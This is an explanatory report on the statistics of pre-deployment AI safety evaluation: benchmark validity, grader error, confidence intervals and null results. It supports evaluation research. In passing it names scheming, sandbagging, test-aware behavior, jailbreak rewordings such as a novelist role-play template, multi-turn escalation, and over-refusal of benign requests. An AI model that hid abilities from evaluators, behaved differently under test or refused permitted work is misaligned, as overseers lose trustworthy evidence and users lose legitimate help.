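# Evidence standards for pre-deployment estimates of AI system safety properties

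## Safety claims, test results and the assumptions between them

Pre-deployment safety evaluation means testing an AI system before its release to judge how safe it will be in use. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks through other programs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of the tests themselves, and outside organizations run others. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how the results feed into a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that ends in a decision on whether to release the system. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the safety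 tests.

A test records what a system did on chosen inputs under chosen conditions, while a safety claim is about what the system will do later, on requests nobody has seen yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings, though he also thinks some findings mean a good deal. How well a result supports a safety claim depends on the assumptions that connect them, which often go unstated.

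### The kinds of evidence

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine how access to the model changes what happens in the world. The table below uses finer categories.

| Kind of evidence | What evaluators observe | What developers cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule | The share of items the system passes | Comparison between models; failure rates on similar items |
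| Red teaming: a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail | Particular failures and the inputs that produced them | A weakness exists, or is hard to find |
| Capability evaluation: a test that seeks the system's best performance | Success or failure at tasks that stand in for a dangerous one | The system can or cannot do X |
| Propensity evaluation: a test of what the system tends to do in a given situation | How often it takes the harmful course when a harmless one is open | The system rarely does X |
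| Safeguard test: an attack on refusals, filters or access limits | Which attacks get through, and at what effort | The safeguards stop X |
| Human uplift trial: people attempt a task with and without the system | The difference in success or speed between the groups | The system does or does not give an attacker real help |
| Simulated deployment: an unreleased model answers real past conversations | The rate of misbehavior in the new answers | How often misbehavior will occur after release |

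In every row, the last column goes further than the middle one. A red team that finds a failure shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the team went looking for it. This point is central to *The Illusion of Evaluation*, by Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft (2026). A randomized uplift trial can show that access to a model caused a difference among its participants during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the extension to other people, tasks or model versions as a separate claim with its own assumptions. Tests for biological risk do not involve carrying out an attack, so, as CSET notes, they measure intermediate things such as the quality of a protocol or the time a plan takes. Simulated deployment comes nearest to measuring frequency in use, which is why Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026)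 proposed it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but it too relies on an assumption, that past conversations resemble future ones.

### One result and four claims

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and gets one reply to each. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, marks 990 of the replies as refusals and the other 10 as answers.

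That count is the observation, and it covers these replies to these requests from this version of the system under this scoring rule. The estimand is the exact quantity somebody wants to know, such as the share of harmful requests that the released system will refuse in its first three months. The estimate is the value the evaluator infers for the estimand, here 99%. The observation and the estimate share a number, so they are easy to confuse.

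"Estimand" is a general term in statistics, and international guidelines for clinical trials set out a framework for defining one. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted that framework to machine learning. Their version has four parts: a metric, a population, a way of acquiring the data and a way of aggregating the results. In the example, what the 99% figure measures depends on how the evaluator decides whether half an answer counts as a refusal, which requests are in scope, who writes them, what happens when graders disagree, and whether to average over requests, users or categories of harm.

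According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. This is a rate per prompt, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A claim about how often users receive harmful responses would need the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate from the card because it does not give the number of harmful responses.

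With the terms fixed, the claims that people build on a result like 990 in 1,000 can be taken in order of ambition.

The claim "It refused 990 of these 1,000 requests" depends only on the grader being accurate. The grader can still be wrong, since it may count a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions as a refusal.

The claim "It refuses about 99% of requests like these" depends on the sampling assumption that the 1,000 requests tested represent a larger set. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. It points out that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the test items must be independent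 of the model. For example, the developer must not have trained on them.

Test results alone do not establish which other requests a safety claim covers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalizations equally well. If a system refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and all of them are blunt, in English and the first message of a conversation, the result fits "it refuses harmful requests" and "it refuses harmful requests that are blunt, in English and in a first message" equally well. Testing requests that deliberately vary in these respects would help to choose between the two generalizations, but testing ten thousand more of the same sort would not.

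The claim *"After release it will refuse about 99% of such requests"* adds deployment assumptions, which are premises about real use that the test does not establish. One is that the mix of requests will be the same as in the test. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test requests were blunt and 100 were disguised, and the model refused all the blunt ones and 90 of the disguised ones. If half the harmful requests after release are disguised, the refusal rate falls to 95% and failures become five times as common, even though the model has not changed. Another assumption is that the released product is the system the evaluator tested, with the same instructions, tools and filters. A third is that users will stop after a refusal. People who want the content will rephrase and try again, and they will share what works.

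*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a case in which language models reached 95% in evaluation but only 34% in deployment. It traces the difference to two assumptions about whether the benchmark reproduced the conditions of use and two about whether its scoring tracked the outcome that mattered. Safety claims based on a system's design are no more reliable than those based on tests. Vendors cited the design of their legal research tools when advertising them as free of invented content, but Reynolds recounts a later evaluation that found such content on more than 17% of queries.

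The claim that a system is safe to release rests on a judgment about which harms matter and how much of them is tolerable, so a refusal rate alone cannot establish it. At a million harmful requests, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 harmful answers. A developer may reasonably accept that if the answers are insults, but even one is too many if it gives usable instructions for a nerve agent. Palia and colleagues argue that a single verified case of that kind can justify restricting access whatever the failure rate. The claim also covers every harm that the 1,000 requests did not test, and it assumes that someone has stated what the benefits are and what happens when the system fails.

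Reynolds argues that a separate study for each step between a test result and a safety claim may not be enough to support the claim. For example, a developer might measure refusals by the bare model, while a bank measures complaints about a chatbot built on that model. Both studies may be sound, but the bank's study does not start from the developer's result, and the two may have only the model's name in common. The steps connect only if the system, population, conditions, outcome and period in one study match those in the next, or if someone provides evidence linking the two.

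### "Cannot", "rarely" and "the safeguards stop it"

Safety claims also differ in kind. A claim may be that a system cannot do something, that it rarely does it, or that its safeguards prevent it, and evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failed test is therefore evidence that a system lacks a capability only if the evaluators obtained its best performance. Obtaining this performance, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, is called elicitation. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because success proves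 that the model has at least that much ability, while failure leaves open that someone else would have got better performance from it.

Developers still make claims of inability. In a structured argument called a safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe damage by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines that argument. DeepMind argued that to cause such damage, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own circumstances, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both. It used test tasks to support the claim of insufficient ability, and published findings and its own threat analysis to support the claim that both abilities are necessary. If the second claim is false,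 the argument fails even if the test scores are perfectly accurate.

"Rarely" is a claim about propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as a systematic tendency in a model's behavior. The claim depends on how often the behavior occurs across the situations the system will meet, not on elicitation. That rate can vary enormously between situations, so "rarely" means very little without a description of them. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that models with a low propensity for harmful choices in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 (2.2%) and o4-mini (7.8%), made such choices at rates of up to 59.3% in scenarios that put them under pressure. Those scenarios are also artificial, so the 59.3% figure does not predict behavior in use.

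A claim that safeguards stop a system from doing X usually assumes that the system could otherwise do X. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), it also assumes that nobody will modify the system to unlock the ability or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same paper classifies trained refusals under arguments that a system is incapable of harm however anyone modifies or uses it. That classification seems wrong, because if a little retraining can remove a refusal, the system still has the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that researchers have got around safeguards with simple changes to the model itself. It also describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited.

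The 1,000-request example belongs mostly under "rarely". A refusal does not show that the model lacks the information. The 990 refusals also show little about the strength of the safeguards, unless the people who wrote the requests tried hard to get past them.

### Three conditions for an inference to deployment

Kaur sets out what any inference from test behavior to behavior in use requires: enough data, representative inputs, and generalization beyond the tested items.

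A test has enough data when its sample is large enough to distinguish a real signal from chance. A thousand requests are enough for a rough estimate of a failure rate near 1%. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a thousand-request test will almost always record no failures, whether or not the system has the flaw.

A larger test sample does not make the inputs more representative if they come from the wrong source. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Regardless of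 these measurements, a test with no failures sets no limit on failures after release unless something links the test inputs to the real ones, because the failures may all come from inputs that users send daily but the test barely covers.

Whether refusals generalize depends on what the model learned. It may refuse because a request is harmful, or because the request has the wording that harmful requests had in training. Both produce the same results on the test set, but a model that relies on wording may comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. An evaluator can probe this by rewriting each item in several ways and comparing refusal rates, and by reserving whole families of attack that the developer has never seen.

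### Stating and defending the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. It names three such assumptions for evaluations of existing models.

- **The threat model is complete.** Evaluators have thought of every route by which the system could cause harm. Independent teams can test this by drawing up their own lists without seeing the developer's; any serious route that only one team finds counts against completeness. Agreement proves less, since all the teams may share a blind spot.
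- **The proxy tasks are valid.** A system that fails the stand-in task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. A single system that fails the proxy and still manages a harmless task of the same difficulty and structure would refute this, as would a second route to the harm that bypasses the proxy.
- **Elicitation was adequate.** The evaluators got close to the system's full ability. One check is to give a second team more time, better tools and permission to retrain the model, and see whether the score rises. Another is the positive control that Kaur recommends: run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and count how often it brings the ability out.

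Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be defensible when the danger is people misusing the system, because evaluators can hope to understand what human attackers would try and can give themselves better access than attackers will have. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions for systems that cause harm while acting on their own, because such a system might find routes that no human thought of or deliberately underperform on the test.

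Seven further assumptions apply when a developer uses today's tests to judge future models. The developer plans to watch for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and to stop in time. The threat list must cover future models, the proxy tasks must capture the precursors, and elicitation must bring them out. The precursors must also be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the gap in computing power between the two must be wide enough for evaluators to notice. Developers must track everything that makes models more capable, and their forecasts must be accurate. Some of these assumptions can be tested. Records of earlier models would show whether the supposed precursor always came first, frequent testing during training would show how abruptly abilities appear, and forecasts written in advance can be scored. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible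 but judge that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the claims about necessity and the gap.

They propose a severe remedy for high-risk systems, which is to stop development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. By their own account, several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so the rule would immediately halt much work. One can reject that rule and keep the requirement to declare assumptions. A more practical limit is that their list is designed for "cannot" claims. It omits whether test inputs match real traffic, which "rarely" claims depend on, and whether the weights will stay secure, which safeguard claims depend on.

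Even the less demanding half of the proposal goes beyond current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' published safety policies, gave one policy 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes. The reviewers found no explicit statement of those assumptions. They gave the 10% because, in the policy, the developer asked evaluators to comment on the robustness of their own methods.

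## What benchmark scores measure and how large their error is

Evaluators can check some of the assumptions behind a safety claim with arithmetic, most easily for benchmarks. To turn a property such as "handles dangerous requests well" into a score, an evaluator chooses a behavior to represent the property, writes prompts that might provoke it, has a grader mark the replies, and averages the marks. Each step adds error, but a conventional error bar covers only the error from sampling the prompts.

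### What a refusal rate leaves out

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people take it to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations, describes the property behind a safety evaluation as a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which covers whether its reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Refusal rate is a convenient substitute because refusals are easy to count, and for requests with no legitimate purpose it comes close to measuring the property itself.

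Refusal tests are a poor measure of safety when the best reply is not a refusal. A model that declines every question about suicide would score very well on such a test but would leave people in danger without support or a pointer to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details. A grader that can only mark replies "refused" or "complied" cannot score such a reply correctly.

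A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard built on biology research prompts, lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. These models refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of benign requests. The refusal rate on dangerous requests is enough for someone worried only about leaks of dangerous information, but it is poor evidence that Kimi K2.6 recognizes danger, since that model refuses nearly all benign requests too. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model with rates of 95% and 3% scores 0.92, and one with rates of 95% and 91% scores 0.04.

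Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, in a weighted mean that favors refusals. Many different pairs of rates produce the same mean, so a buyer needs to see both. The index also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This fairly imitates what a motivated attacker would face, but one score can cover a model together with its provider's filters while another covers a model alone. The difference between two such scores doesn't measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

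The form of a question also affects what a correct answer shows. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Both versions test geography, but a correct answer to the second is much weaker evidence of knowledge. In her biosecurity example, a model's ability to spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it could help somebody work out why a real experiment failed. Ryan reports a similar warning from Anthropic that results can change between multiple-choice and open questions, and even with the arrangement of the options.

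Anthropic's other main complaint is about tests that consist of one prompt and one reply, because people who want harmful information tend to work up to it. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from the post in which a user develops a romance scam step by step while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem innocent, and the intention shows only in the whole conversation. The company recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, and failing the whole conversation if any reply in it is inappropriate.

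Testing whole conversations instead of single replies changes what is measured as well as making the test more realistic. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of being bad, a conversation with ten replies would fail 9.6% of the time. Replies in one conversation are not independent, since pressure can build up or a model can settle into refusing, so nobody can calculate the rate per conversation from the rate per reply. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models both ways and found that single-turn results did not reliably predict multi-turn ones. Using simulated users adds the assumption that the model playing the attacker pushes about as hard and as cleverly as real attackers do.

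### What 210 benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks to see how common such shortcuts are. The team coded each benchmark by hand for which risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its scores to the real world. They ask readers to treat the counts as trends rather than precise measurements.

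Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) rely on single-turn exchanges. For 170 (81%), the designers fixed in advance both the type of failure and the prompts meant to trigger it. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and seven search for unanticipated risks. Only 72 document their blind spots.

The 81% figure is not as bad as it may sound, because a fixed set of known failures is a good way to find out whether an old problem has come back. *How we measure alignment* says OpenAI builds such a set whenever it identifies a new failure and tracks it across generations of models. A good result on these sets is not evidence about failures nobody has written down. Some gaps in the evidence also have practical causes. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access after incidents of its own, and during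 such a halt there is less evidence about how models behave online.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) use a pass or fail proportion as their main or only measure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels. A proportion also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request, so Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate in a category by the category's share of real traffic. On a benchmark called AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19.4% of prompts for sexual content and 15.2% of prompts about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content is 5.93% of queries and violence and extremism 0.79%. Weighted by these shares, the failures are 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries, almost a tenfold gap.

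The calculation assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on benchmark prompts in the same category. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks read quite differently from real queries, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Yu and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

Yu and colleagues also estimate an expected liability of about $10,000 a year. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests by the share of adversarial queries, the chance of a lawsuit, the traffic of a platform with 1,000 daily users and a typical damages award of $31,591. That award is a geometric mean, which understates the ordinary average when a few awards are enormous. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average, and therefore the expected liability, is about 13 times higher. A failure rate well under 1% can still be expensive,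 but the size of the estimate depends more on the damages figure than on anything the benchmark measured.

Weighting by use also changes what a score measures. In a test of mental-health conversations with American teenagers, the same researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury. They estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model. Most of that difference comes from their estimates of each company's share of use, 59% for OpenAI and 3% for Anthropic. The harm estimate suits a regulator deciding where to look first, but not somebody choosing a model for a school.

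### Errors by the grader

Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it marks as acceptable. The failure rate that comes out of a test is a mixture of failures caught and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

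true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a grader marked 10 of 1,000 replies as harmful answers. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is (0.01 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is zero, because a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a hundred would produce about ten flags from a model that never fails. At the same sensitivity, the corrected rate is 0.005 / 0.895, or about 0.56%, with a specificity of 99.5%, and 1.11% with perfect specificity. Raising the assumed specificity from 99% to 99.5% therefore changes the estimate from no failures to about one in 180 requests. Sensitivity matters much less here. At 99.5% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 0.56% to 0.63%.

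Establishing specificity that precisely takes a lot of human labor. If people check 1,000 acceptable replies and find that the grader got 99.5% of them right, the margin of error is about 0.4 points either way, which barely excludes 99%. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points takes about 5,000 replies. When failures are rare, it takes less work to have people read every flagged reply and throw out the false alarms, which in the example means reading ten replies. This doesn't catch the failures that the grader missed, which are hard to find because, at this failure rate and sensitivity, only about one in a thousand unflagged replies would be a miss.

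Published checks on model graders tend to be much smaller. Yu and colleagues used a model to grade their mental-health conversations and report that it matched expert judgment exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the 95% interval for that agreement runs from roughly 59% to 88%. Most disagreements arose where the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state, so they are probably systematic, and more items of the same kind would not average them out.

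A single figure for how often a grader agrees with experts is the wrong summary when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a grader that passes every reply agrees with the experts 99% of the time.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the two error rates separately. The method, which Anthropic uses to look for misuse, asks Claude to assess the safety of each conversation straight after replying. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is useful for choosing conversations for closer review, but the share flagged would be a misleading estimate of how common harmful conversations are unless it was corrected for both error rates. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would flag 78 harmful and 999 harmless conversations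 out of 100,000, and the raw rate would be almost eleven times the true one.

Two features of that result apply to model graders in general. First, the grader was compared with another model rather than with human experts, so the figures measure agreement with that model and miss any errors the two share. Second, sensitivity varied with the cases, rising to 94% for conversations that the stronger classifier gave high priority. The correction formula treats sensitivity as fixed, so an evaluator who measures it on blatant failures and applies it to a test full of subtle ones will underestimate the true failure rate.

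Model graders also have known biases. According to Business Standard's account of the Anthropic post, some graders miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer replies and to models made by the same company. A grader may also pass a harmful reply because it contains a warning. Anthropic recommends validating graders against human experts. When the failure rate is low, the most important thing to check is how often the grader flags harmless replies.

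### The luck of the draw

Even with a perfect grader, the measured failure rate depends partly on which prompts happen to be drawn. This sample of 1,000 prompts produced 10 failures, but another from the same source might have produced 7 or 14. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a failure rate p on n independent prompts, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.31 percentage points for a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The upper end is more than four times the lower, although the same interval seems precise when expressed as a refusal rate of 98.4% to 99.6%.

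This interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the possible results as a symmetrical bell curve around the observed one. The approximation is poor near zero, because a count of failures cannot go below zero and its distribution is skewed. One failure in 100 prompts gives an interval from −1% to 3%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that *RefusalBench* reports for its rates, runs from 0.2% to 5.4% on the same data. The normal approximation understates the upper end, which is the part that matters for safety, by almost half.

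If a model's true failure rate is 1%, more than a third of 100-prompt tests will record no failures. The standard error formula then gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. Counting those tests, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The formula also requires independent prompts, and benchmark prompts often are not. A common way to write a large set is to take a few templates ("You are a chemist in a novel. Explain how to make ...") and fill in different substances. A model that falls for the novelist template with one substance is likely to fall for it with others, so the fiftieth variant adds little. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

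design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if all its variants succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. For 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, m is 50. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 169 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.76 points.

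With ρ at 0.1, 20 templates can never be worth more than 200 independent prompts, however many variants an evaluator writes. The same 1,000 prompts spread over 200 templates, five to each, would be worth about 714. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore add new kinds of attack before rewording old ones. Several replies to the same prompt also form a cluster, so the 1,640 responses behind the Claude 2 figure were worth between 328 and 1,640 independent ones, depending on how similar the five replies to each prompt were.

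### These questions or questions like them

How much repeated replies help depends on the estimand. This is the main subject of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), the full NIST report on benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

An invented example shows why the two need different intervals. Suppose a model never fails on 980 of 1,000 prompts and fails half the time on the other 20, so its average failure rate is 1%. Test results vary within prompts, because each of the 20 risky ones may or may not produce a failure in a given run. They also vary between prompts, because a different draw from the same source might have contained 12 risky prompts, or 30. An interval for the failure rate on exactly these 1,000 prompts has to allow only for the variation within prompts, while an interval for the rate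 on all prompts like these has to allow for both.

| Replies per prompt | Standard error for these 1,000 prompts | Standard error for all prompts like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 points | 0.31 points |
| 10 | 0.07 points | 0.23 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.22 points |

Repeating the same prompts eventually removes all the uncertainty about accuracy on the fixed set (benchmark accuracy), but less than a third of the uncertainty about accuracy on the wider set (generalized accuracy). Only new prompts can reduce the rest. The textbook formula gives 0.31 points in the first row for both, so, as NIST explains, it is valid for generalized accuracy but too cautious for benchmark accuracy. Safety claims almost always need generalized accuracy, because attackers do not restrict themselves to the benchmark.

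Keller and colleagues propose using generalized linear mixed models to extract more information from the same data. These models usually treat the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a term for the AI system's ability and a term for the question's difficulty, with the difficulties drawn at random from a common distribution, typically a bell curve. Fitting many systems at once lets the analyst pool what their answers show about each question. The method assumes that the distribution has the chosen shape, that the questions are a representative sample of the wider set of possible questions and, in the simplest version, that a question that is hard for one system is equally hard for the rest. Analysts can partly check these assumptions against the data, and the checks can also expose faults in the benchmark.

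The study applied this to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, every method gave similar accuracy estimates, but the interval widths differed. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The mixed model's difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so either machines and people struggle with different questions or the labels are unreliable.

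Splitting the variation into its two parts can distinguish tasks that have the same average score. The systems scored about 83% both on a task with small tables of data and on one about formal fallacies. They tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but their results on the fallacies varied more from one attempt to the next. The same split would be useful in a safety test, because a 1% failure rate might mean that one prompt in a hundred always works or that every prompt works one time in a hundred. In the first case, an attacker has to find the right prompt, but others can then use it too. In the second, anyone who sends the same request about 70 times has an even chance of getting an answer.

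None of the three benchmarks measures safety, however, and the gain in precision may not extend to benchmarks that do. A mixed model needs plenty of both right and wrong answers to estimate difficulty. Ten failures in 1,000 prompts provide very little evidence about which prompts are difficult, so the estimates depend more on the assumed bell curve and less on data than they did in the NIST study. The method looks more promising for sets of strong attacks, where models fail often enough to estimate difficulty from the data.

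### Comparing two models

Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Even as a claim about those tests alone, this requires a difference larger than chance would produce. When failures are rare, showing such a difference takes more data than most people would guess.

Suppose that the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. The number of independent prompts that each model needs is approximately

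n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, z₁ sets the risk of announcing an improvement that does not exist and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real one. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that four out of five such tests would detect the improvement, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. The answer is about 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, needs about 4,670. With 1,000 prompts each, the evaluator would expect 10 failures against 5 and would detect the improvement little more than one time in three. A failure to find a difference on a set of that size is therefore no evidence that the two models are equally safe.

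Showing that a model's rate is below a fixed limit takes fewer prompts than showing that it is below another model's rate. If the new model's true rate is 0.5%, showing with the same confidence and power that it is below a limit of 1% takes about 2,000 prompts in total, compared with 7,358 for the comparison with the old model. The gap is half a percentage point in both cases, but the limit is a chosen number with no error, while the old model's rate is an estimate whose uncertainty adds to that of the new model's rate. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a model meets an absolute standard but poor evidence that it improves on the previous model.

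Running both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because the models often fail on the same ones and those shared failures cancel out. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, about 1,230 prompts are enough. Writing prompts from templates increases the number needed. If each model had its own set of prompts, with 50 per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, the number needed would rise from 3,679 to about 21,700 per model.

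Grading errors do not necessarily cancel out when two models are compared. If the grader is equally accurate on both, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but leave their order intact. Suppose, however, that the old model's true failure rate is 1% and the new model's is 0.5%. The grader catches 90% of failures by either model, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of the old model's acceptable replies and 1.5% of the new model's, perhaps because of their style. The observed rates are then about 1.4% for the old model and 1.9% for the new one, so the safer model looks worse, and testing more prompts will not fix this. A bias toward models from the grader's own developer would have this effect, which is a good reason to check the grader separately on each model in a comparison.

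Even a sound comparison does not show why the newer model did better. Anthropic's recommendations distinguish tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular intervention changed its behavior. Successive releases usually differ in many ways, so crediting the improvement to a new safety technique would require comparing two versions that differ only in that technique.

There is some evidence that tests predict how models rank in real use better than they predict rates of behavior. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in a test with how often they did so in comparable production cases. Models that often reasoned about what the test was looking for respected warnings more often in production, so the test understated their rate. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production. A developer could reasonably use such a test to choose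 between two release candidates without having a reliable estimate of how often either will misbehave.

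## What a test with no failures shows about rare harms

A developer can choose between two release candidates by ranking them, but for the most serious harms it needs to know how often the system could fail. Tests for these harms often end in a null result, meaning that evaluators looked for the harmful behavior and did not observe it. The observed failure rate is then zero, but the true rate may be well above zero. How high the true rate could plausibly be depends mainly on the size of the test.

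### The highest rate that a clean test leaves open

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of requests, and that one failure does not make another more likely. It gets through one request without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n requests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

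Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation of the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The AdvBench collection has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. Over 10 million similar requests, that rate would produce about 57,000 failures. This figure is an upper bound at the same confidence level, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero.

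| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

Getting the last column down to one failure would take about 30 million tests without a failure. For a deployment of any size, an evaluator who wants to rule out more than one expected failure has to run about three times as many tests as there will be requests. No developer can do that before release for a product with millions of users.

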